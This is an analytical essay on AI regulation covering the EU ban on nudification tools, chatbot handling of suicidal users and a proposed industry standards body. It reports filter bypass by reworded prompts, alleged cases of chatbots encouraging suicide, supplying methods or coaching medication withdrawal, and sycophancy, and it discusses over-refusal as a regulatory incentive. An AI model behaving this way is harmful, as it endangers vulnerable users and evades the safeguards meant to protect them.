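Article 5(1)(ba) of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers adults as well as children. It applies to systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. It applies when the person has not given free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent "for that generation or manipulation". A woman who agreed to pose for a photo, even a nude one, has therefore not agreed to an AI system making a more explicit version.

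A law's recitals explain the reasons for its rules. They don't bind anyone by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives definitions that the article leaves out:

- *Intimate parts* include the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.
- *Realistic* means that the face, voice or body looks or sounds credible. The setting can be absurd, and the body need not match the person's real one. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban.
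- *Partial nudity* is outside the ban if the image shows no intimate parts and no sexually explicit activity.

Because of the last exclusion, a system that produced only pictures like the one of Ebba Busch in a bikini would probably not break the law, even though that picture helped to provoke it. Many of the images in the CCDH estimate would also fall outside the law, although some very revealing swimwear might expose enough to count. The legislators had a reason for the exclusion, since a ban on partial nudity could have caught virtual fitting rooms that show customers in swimwear. But a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake picture of her in a bikini would get little help from this law and would have to rely on others, such as those protecting her image and privacy.

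Article 5(1b) excludes from the ban edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act. For example, a photographer can use AI to brighten a nude portrait or replace its background.

Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive, regardless of consent. The ban includes wholly synthetic material. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explanation by an international network of reporting hotlines, points out that AI tools can produce such material without starting from a photo of an existing child. The only exception is for people with a defence under national law, such as police officers gathering evidence. The recitals also mention specialists who test whether a system complies with the ban.

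### When a provider breaks the law

Almost any powerful image model could produce a prohibited picture if someone tried long enough. Banning every such model would have removed most image generators from the market, so Article 5(1a) limits providers' liability to two situations.

One is that producing prohibited material is the system's *intended purpose*. The Act defines that purpose by the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. A site advertised with the words "undress anyone" has that intended purpose, even if its terms of service require consent.

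The other situation covers systems with a different purpose, such as Grok. The provider breaks the law if both of these statements are true:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or user features make prohibited material a *reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome*, without significant technical modification by the user.
2. The system lacks *reasonable and adequate* safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

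"Foreseeable" is easy to apply here, because after January 2026 no provider of a photo editor could plausibly claim to be surprised by requests to undress people. "Reproducible" is harder to interpret. It presumably excludes a single result that nobody can obtain again, but the article doesn't specify whether reproducibility is judged on one prompt or over a user's repeated attempts. If a filter stops 98% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 50 different wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one prohibited image.

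A safeguard is *reasonable* if it suits the specific system. It is *adequate*, according to the recitals, if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood. The provider has to account for foreseeable attempts to trick the system as well as direct requests. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, restricting use, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report it. These measures include almost every kind of guardrail that providers use, and providers may choose which ones to adopt under the law.

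The duty to correct misuse makes part of the feedback loop compulsory. A provider that blocks most requests but ignores reports of a phrase that gets past the filter could still lack adequate safeguards. The duty goes further than the reporting systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which don't promise that a report will lead to a fix. But the EU sets no deadline for the fix and doesn't require the provider to tell the victim about it. Chinese providers, by contrast, must tell users the outcome of their complaints.

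Correction is hardest for models that people download, because a developer can't repair copies already on other people's computers. According to the recitals, the measures should take account of how a provider releases its system, including open-source releases. Koever reports that AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, had warned against making open-source developers liable for every possible misuse by others. She explains that under the new rules, someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified system. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not apply to the practices banned in Article 5.

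### Who counts as a user

The Act uses "provider" more broadly than people in the industry often do. A company that builds a nudifier on someone else's model and offers it under its own name is a provider and has a provider's duties.

A deployer, as the Act defines the term, breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for shampoo advertisements does not break the ban, and neither does an employee who gets a nude image by accident.

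The ban mainly applies to companies that supply apps for making these images. The Journal reports that it also applies to anyone who uses such an app to make them, but that is probably too broad. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, and it exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity from deployers' obligations. A teenager at home who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo would probably not break the AI Act, though the teenager may well commit a crime under national law.

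### A photo editor and a nudifier

A company might offer a general photo editor that people use to remove backgrounds and try on clothes. If a user uploads a picture of a colleague and types "take off her shirt", the editor blocks the request. A separate classifier checks every finished image for nudity. When a user reports that the phrase "show the anatomy underneath" gets past both safeguards, the company blocks the phrase the next day and tests similar ones.

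A dedicated nudifier accepts the same photo, asks the user to tick a box confirming that the colleague has consented, and returns a nude image. The law would probably treat the two products, and Grok as it was in early January 2026, as follows:

| | Photo editor | Grok in early January 2026 | Nudifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are nude images of real people its intended purpose? | No | No | Yes |
| Are they foreseeable and reproducible? | Foreseeable, but hard to reproduce | Very likely for revealing images; less clear for nudity | Yes |
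| Does it have adequate safeguards? | Probably | No | No, because a tick proves nothing about the colleague |
| Is it lawful? | Probably | Not if users could readily obtain nudity | No |

A nudifier could in theory become lawful. Under the recitals, a system intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. An app might ask the person in the photo to record a short live video agreeing to the specific image, then check that the faces match. Hardly any customer who wanted a fake nude of a colleague would use such an app, and the requirement is presumably meant to have that effect.

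Silvia Semenzin, a researcher quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*, argued that the people making the images should have to prove consent, instead of victims having to prove its absence. For dedicated tools, the recitals partly address this by putting much of the burden on the provider. They do less about a related complaint from the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz, that victims have to show they are identifiable. For example, a woman whose face is cropped out of an image may recognise her own tattoo but struggle to persuade a regulator that anyone else would.

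### Whether the standard is too vague

The law doesn't specify how many prohibited images make a company's safeguards inadequate. The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material, while under the recitals, measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood are enough. If users of the photo editor make 10,000 attempts a day to create prohibited images and the filters stop 98%, the system still produces 200 of them daily. One regulator might consider that a good result for a difficult problem, while another might judge it inadequate because it leaves 200 victims. Companies have good reason to complain that they can't know which regulator is right when they face large fines.

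An unclear rule can also make companies too cautious. The recitals protect medical simulations, consensual images and non-realistic art, but Article 5 does not penalise a provider for refusing to generate them, whereas China's standard limits refusals. A small company may find it safest to block every image with bare skin, including a surgeon's illustration of a breast reconstruction for a patient who has agreed to it.

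Fixed numbers would also have problems. A company could tune its filter to a known set of test prompts, and a pass mark that was demanding in July might be trivial by December, or worthless once users found a new way around the filter. The same percentage would also mean different things for a medical imaging tool with 500 users and a chatbot on a social network with hundreds of millions. The reference to the state of the art lets the requirement rise as filters improve, without a new law each time. Because safeguards must also demonstrably work, a company with poor filters couldn't defend itself just by showing that its competitors' filters were equally poor.

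Flexible wording is the better choice for the law, but it needs more precise guidance to accompany it. The Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before they had a final explanation of how to do so. The final guidelines could help a great deal by specifying, for example, how many attempts a tester should make, which tricks to include, and how soon a provider should fix a reported failure. The Commission could keep the test prompts secret and update the figures each year.

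The vagueness matters most to companies like the maker of the photo editor, because a company that sells nude pictures of people's colleagues can easily tell that the law covers its product.

### The first day

On the morning of 2 December, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Their main effort to comply with the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. These sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

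To avoid undressing a real person, the testers uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This is strong evidence that the sites are easy to use, but it doesn't quite prove a breach, because the law protects identifiable people and the person in the picture did not exist. A site could claim that it checks photos of real people more carefully, which would be surprising, but outsiders can't rule it out without testing a photo of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process images or set up a legally protected test with donated photos.

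UA.News credits the same nine-in-ten finding to the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. *Targeted and Ignored*, which the think tank published, has an author who also worked on the article by Mantzarlis, so the two reports should not count as independent confirmation.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For most large companies the higher of the two applies, but *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower. A chatbot company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €700 million, while a nudifier business with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €140,000. If half of the nudifier's turnover were profit, it would still have €860,000 after paying the maximum. Regulators will need to get such sites off the market, because their owners may treat a fine alone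 as a business expense.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Under the recitals, the AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large platforms. Grok meets both conditions. A small nudifier running on another company's open model would normally fall to a national authority.

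The least prepared regulators are therefore responsible for the companies that are hardest to catch. UA.News, citing Politico, reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no authority for the AI Act 15 months after the deadline, and that appointments in 11 other countries were temporary. Germany is better prepared. Koever reports that its Federal Network Agency has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the Act, though it also has many other AI rules to enforce.

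A German regulator may have no practical way to collect a fine from an anonymous company outside the EU, but the company still needs customers to find it and pay. Mantzarlis found nudifiers relying on services from Cloudflare and Google, and an advertisement on Meta for the platform behind one of them. At least two sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudifiers off their services. Shultz and colleagues want to go further and impose duties on payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. Regulating the companies that nudifiers depend on is probably the most promising approach to offshore sites, because a few large companies are much easier to find than hundreds of small ones.

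The law is likely to work better on mainstream products. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue that the law should at least make large companies think harder about safeguards. A company like SpaceXSI has a known address, a large turnover and a product it wants to keep selling in Europe, so the threat of a fine gives it a reason to repair its filters.

### Why agreement came first here

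Companies had begun to agree on measures against child abuse material well before the Grok incident. In April 2024, Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a group concerned with responsible technology, announced shared commitments. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Some of these companies still disagree about erotica, political campaigning and much else.

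The companies committed to look for abuse material in their training data and remove it, to evaluate models for child safety before release, and to keep responding to new risks afterwards. This is closer to a shared procedure than a shared test, because the companies did not agree on a maximum violation rate. Many of them had already cooperated on the subject by matching uploads against common lists of known abuse images.

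Three things made this agreement easier than one on hate speech or political persuasion would have been. Child sexual abuse material is already a crime in most countries, so the companies didn't have to settle a moral argument. Most people will also tolerate mistaken refusals, accepting ten blocked harmless pictures to stop one sexual image of a child. And a respectable company loses almost no business by refusing, since few of its customers would admit to wanting the material.

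Intimate images of adults are harder to screen because the same picture can be lawful or abusive depending on whether the person agreed to it, and a classifier can't be used to determine consent from the image. Providers can avoid the problem by refusing all nude images of real people, though this also blocks a few legitimate uses. Even so, company rules against such images went from rare in 2024 to common by late 2026.

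Public anger at Grok and the nature of the harm probably both sped up the change. A person who appears in a fake nude can show a legislator exactly what happened to her, which is much harder for someone who received slightly biased political advice. Legislators could also act against companies that had made no voluntary commitments. xAI had not signed the 2024 commitments, so those did not oblige it to do anything about Grok.

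## Conversations about suicide

A flat refusal is the right answer to a request for a fake nude of a colleague and does almost no damage, but it can leave someone who says they want to die more alone than before. A company wouldn't put "I can't discuss this topic" on a list of prohibited outputs, yet a chatbot that gives that reply to a suicidal person may have failed them badly.

Advice that is harmless in most conversations can also be harmful in one about suicide. Suppose a teenager who has been messaging a chatbot about suicide for an hour says that her family never listens, and it replies, "You don't owe them an explanation." That could steer her away from the people best able to help. An output restriction can block instructions for suicide, but it doesn't specify how the chatbot should respond to her.

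OpenAI wants ChatGPT to do more than refuse when a user talks about suicide. It wants the chatbot to avoid facilitating harm, calm the situation and guide the user towards help. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States and to Samaritans in the United Kingdom.

### How three chatbots answered 30 questions

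In August 2025, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues published a test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the journal *Psychiatric Services*. Clinicians sorted 30 hypothetical questions about suicide into five levels of risk. The researchers then put each question to each chatbot 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly (HealthDay, *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, 2025).

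The lowest-risk questions were about general statistics, and the highest-risk ones were about specific methods. The middle group included a request for advice from a person who reported suicidal thoughts, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*.

The chatbots handled the lowest- and highest-risk questions well. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and none of the three chatbots directly answered a very-high-risk one. But they hardly distinguished between the levels in between. Their odds of directly answering a low-, medium- or high-risk question did not differ significantly from their odds of directly answering a very-low-risk one.

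Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT answered a question directly half the time, Claude would do so about 67% of the time and Gemini about 8%.

The researchers measured whether answers were direct, not whether they were good, so these figures don't show that Gemini is the safest. A person asking for advice about suicidal thoughts needs some kind of direct reply. When the chatbots declined to answer, they typically pointed people to professionals, friends or a crisis line.

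McBain's team tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all old models now. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found the same weakness at intermediate risk in other studies, but these also used older models. In one of those studies, chatbots underrated the most urgent cases among military veterans and overrated the least urgent. GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every veteran, which doesn't help a clinician decide whom to admit first.

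There is little evidence on newer models. *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026) reports a pilot study of Gemini 2.5 Flash and points out that a model may detect suicidal language and still fail to match its response to the level of risk. A pilot on one model can't show whether the industry has fixed the problem.

### What the families allege

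Associated Press' *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide related queries* (2025) reports that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the day McBain's study appeared. Matt and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life and gave him information about methods.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company said that, if the harm could be attributed to any cause, it was at least partly due to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The word "unforeseeable" is questionable because OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so it had foreseen the general danger, even if it had not foreseen this particular failure.

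In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Raine's is among them. Coordination lets one court handle the preparation for trial without ruling on the claims. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

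In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In November, Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported a suit alleging that Google's Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. These claims are still unproven.

The earlier cases against Character.AI, the role-playing app, ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had let him develop a harmful attachment to its chatbots and had not responded adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. Citing court documents, Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it in the moments before his death. A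 filter built to catch suicide instructions would not be expected to block that phrase.

Garcia also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports Google's response that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had no role in designing or managing its model. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, but the terms were not immediately available.

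By then, Character.AI had announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer.

### Why long conversations are harder

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, acknowledging that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer its training should have prevented.

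OpenAI did not explain the mechanism in detail. A likely explanation is that a language model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far. Hundreds of intimate messages may influence the next answer more than fine-tuning examples that mostly looked like short exchanges.

Longer conversations would be riskier even if the model's answers didn't get worse as they went on, because the model has more chances to fail. Suppose each answer has a 99.5% chance of being acceptable, independent of the others. The chance of at least one bad answer in 200 is then 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the answers also got worse over the conversation, the chance would be higher. A test that asks single questions, as McBain's did, can't detect either problem.

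OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers had sometimes released content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. Such adjustments usually block more harmless answers too, and the person left without one may be a bereaved parent trying to understand a child's death.

### How OpenAI changed the answers

In early September 2025, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and to introduce parental controls. It then updated the default model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

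OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, outside experts reviewed the definitions, and engineers trained the model further. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's answers. Their input was a better training signal than the thumbs-up ratings that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, because a person in crisis may well prefer an answer that agrees with them.

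OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method can change the estimate considerably.

For suicide and self-harm, it reported three measures of improvement:

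| Evidence | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate from live conversations | Updated GPT-5 with the August version | 65% fewer answers that fell short |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 answers to hard prompts | Updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired answers |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 hard conversations | Updated GPT-5 with the previous version | 91% acceptable, up from 77% |

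The measures are fairly consistent. The success rate rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. It also claimed more than 95% reliability in a new set of difficult long conversations.

OpenAI itself decided what counted as a good answer, ran the automated tests and estimated the change in live conversations. It called the clinicians independent, though they belonged to a network the company had built. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the measurement on the same conversations.

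The automated grading deserves particular caution. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) found that all three language models they tested rated replies to people with suicidal thoughts as more appropriate than experts in suicide prevention did. OpenAI may have corrected for this tendency in its own grader, but the 91% would be more convincing with evidence that it had.

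The clinicians also sometimes disagreed with each other, reaching the same verdict on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Two people who each rejected half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time. Against that baseline, the clinicians' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Their judgement still has value, but results on a shared test with a 95% pass mark could depend partly on which clinicians wrote it.

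OpenAI said in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but in outside tests by CCDH from the same period, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on prompts about self-harm and related subjects. The two comparisons used different prompts and definitions, so both could be right, and neither shows whether the October update worked.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a further change to address danger that builds up gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, called safety summaries, that carry important facts from one conversation to the next. If a user mentions suicide on Monday and asks a question that seems ordinary on Thursday, ChatGPT can take Monday's message into account. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns.

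The company reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in internal tests. It didn't give the starting rate, so the figure is hard to interpret. A rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but the first leaves four times as many failures.

### What American laws require

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. This count will be easy to collect but hard to interpret, because it would rise if more users were in danger, but also if a chatbot began showing a crisis hotline to users who were only discussing suicide in fiction, such as in *Romeo and Juliet*.

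In September 2026, California replaced SB 243's rules for known minors with a longer set called Adam's Law. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that the law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts customer service bots and some other systems.

New York has had a companion law since November 2025. A second one, signed in October 2026 and in force from January 2027, goes further. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) describes both. The main requirements in the two states are:

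| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | A documented protocol with referrals, and action on credible, imminent threats involving a child | A protocol to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Disclosure | Periodic notices to children during long sessions that they are talking to AI | A notice at the start and at least every three hours |
| Protection of minors | Parental controls and, by default, limits of one hour at a time and two hours a day | A ban on 12 "unsafe" features |
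| Checks | A risk assessment before release and an independent audit | Lawsuits by the attorney general and a public complaints website |

Washington's HB 2225, which also takes effect in January 2027, has the same basic elements: disclosure, a crisis protocol and extra protection for minors.

These laws mostly prescribe procedures. None gives a script for answering someone who says they want to die, which is sensible when clinicians disagree about how to respond. A company can decide how its chatbot asks whether the person is safe, as long as the chatbot detects the danger and offers a way to get help.

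New York's second law is the main exception, because it bans certain kinds of output. A companion chatbot may not encourage minors to harm themselves, to keep their conversations secret or to avoid professional help. It also may not flatter them, offer "personal opinions" or suggest that it has a personal relationship with them. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per violation, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026).

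The ban on encouraging secrecy addresses a danger that most companies' lists of prohibited outputs would miss. The ban on flattery will be harder to apply. If a 15-year-old says she finally told her mother about her suicidal thoughts, "that took courage" is arguably flattery, but it is also a good reply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, similarly questioned where normal responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins in the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

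Rules about memory could also obstruct OpenAI's safety summaries, a useful safeguard that depends on remembering information about a user's mental health from earlier sessions. New York bars companion chatbots from using such information about minors. California makes companies turn off lasting memory for children by default, with some provisions for those aged 16 and over. Legislators had good reason to stop companies from using a child's worries to prolong conversations, but regulators will need to clarify whether companies may use that information for the child's protection.

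Congress had not settled on a federal rule by late October 2026. The House of Representatives passed a package of child safety measures in June, but differences with Senate versions left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, some of which cover chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless". Another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, would set a federal framework for chatbot providers, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

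### A duty of care or fixed rules

A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. If chatbot companies had this duty, a court could examine a whole conversation and the decisions behind the product, instead of asking whether one sentence was in a prohibited category. California's new law already has a similar requirement that companies identify risks to children and take measures that reasonably reduce them.

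Such a duty can cover failures nobody thought to list, such as "come home". But a company may not learn what counts as reasonable until someone has died and a court has ruled. The Character.AI settlements produced no such ruling. The company's bankruptcy also suggests a limit to deterrence, because a startup short of money may have little left to pay a later claimant.

Fixed rules are clearer, and one family argues that OpenAI should have used one in a case that didn't involve suicide. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for coming off her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports the family's argument that OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives its guidance on medical advice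 less authority. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model involved.

The comparison with copyright is embarrassing for OpenAI. A fixed rule against chatbots planning a patient's withdrawal from prescribed medicine seems reasonable, but a rule against all advice about medicine would be too broad. It could stop a chatbot from telling a patient that quitting a drug suddenly is dangerous and that she should call her neurologist first. Similarly, a ban on information about suicide methods is easy to defend, but a ban on discussing suicide at all would prevent the chatbot from responding when someone asks for help.

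Both approaches raise privacy problems, because a company has to examine conversations to find users in danger. Suppose a detector checks a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk. If it finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 11,400 people, only one in eight of whom is at risk. That is acceptable if flagged users get a gentle question and a crisis number, but it would be awful if a police officer came to their door. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations are so private, although it might refer users who posed an imminent threat to others. This policy is defensible, but a user who describes an immediate plan and ignores every suggestion to seek help is a hard case for it.

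Age checks add another intrusion. California's law lets a company avoid them by treating every user as a child. An adult who talks to a chatbot because she can't afford a therapist might then reach the daily limit for children in the middle of a bad night.

The objection that should worry legislators most is that a duty of care could reduce access to help. If companies face large damages for a bad answer and nothing for a useless one, their lawyers will prefer refusals. Some people have nobody else to talk to, and others will tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a doctor. No one has shown how many of these people are helped or harmed overall by chatbots. A duty of care should therefore also count abandoning a user in crisis as a failure.

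American courts are usually suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, which makes New York's ban on a chatbot's "personal opinions" an obvious target for a free speech challenge. A duty to test a product and repair known faults is easier to defend, though it also affects what the product may say. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. The case settled before a higher court could consider the question.

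The best arrangement is probably a short list of fixed rules covering method information and encouragement of suicide, plus a duty to handle the rest of the conversation with reasonable care. Companies would then need a way to know in advance what reasonable care involves. McBain suggested one in 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*, saying that companies could point to transparent benchmarks that any user can review. Such a benchmark would need to test long conversations as well as single questions, and it should penalise cold refusals. It could also leave out answers on which clinicians are evenly split, so that no company fails for giving an answer that half of them support.

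## The companies' plan for a standards authority

A benchmark for conversations about suicide would need an organisation to run it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Such a body could in principle set common limits on what chatbots produce, but its planners have so far concentrated on whether the most powerful models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

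### How the plan developed

The idea came from a 14 July essay by Demis Hassabis, then head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* quotes the essay at length. Hassabis wanted the United States to set up the body under federal supervision, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would have to hire first-rate researchers and pay for large-scale tests.

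The body would first define benchmarks for a "frontier-class" model. Developers would voluntarily share models that met those benchmarks for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs that an AI agent was deceiving people or getting around its guardrails. They would update the tests every quarter at first and eventually write their own secret tests. Once the process was shown to work, a frontier model might have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

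In an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis called the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model a "warning shot". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped to have the new body running before the end of the year.

Sam Altman of OpenAI called the proposal "thoughtful", and Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also endorsed it. But the heads of the leading companies agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Altman preferred an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

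etnet 經濟通's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that staff from the three companies had been meeting since July. The White House had considered a public–private regulator of its own and drafted an executive order. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that this effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

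On 24 September, the news site The Information reported that the companies planned to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided who could join or whether the authority would run tests itself, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments.

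The same three companies had already founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, with Microsoft. One person who had worked with the Forum warned that companies sometimes respond to public worry by creating another institution. By early December, the companies had not publicly confirmed a launch of the standards authority. Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, was by then backing separate voluntary principles presented by King Charles. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), those principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

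### Where FINRA gets its force

The companies' plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals and watches the markets for manipulation, all funded by its members' fees. Federal law also gives FINRA two powers that an industry club lacks.

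A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA. If a broker keeps trading a retired customer's savings just to collect commissions, FINRA can fine him or bar him from the industry, and his firm can't leave FINRA and carry on as before. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval to change its rules, and brokers can appeal to the SEC against FINRA's penalties. This oversight makes it harder for big firms to write rules that suit only themselves.

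| | Who has to join | Public supervisor | Penalty for breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
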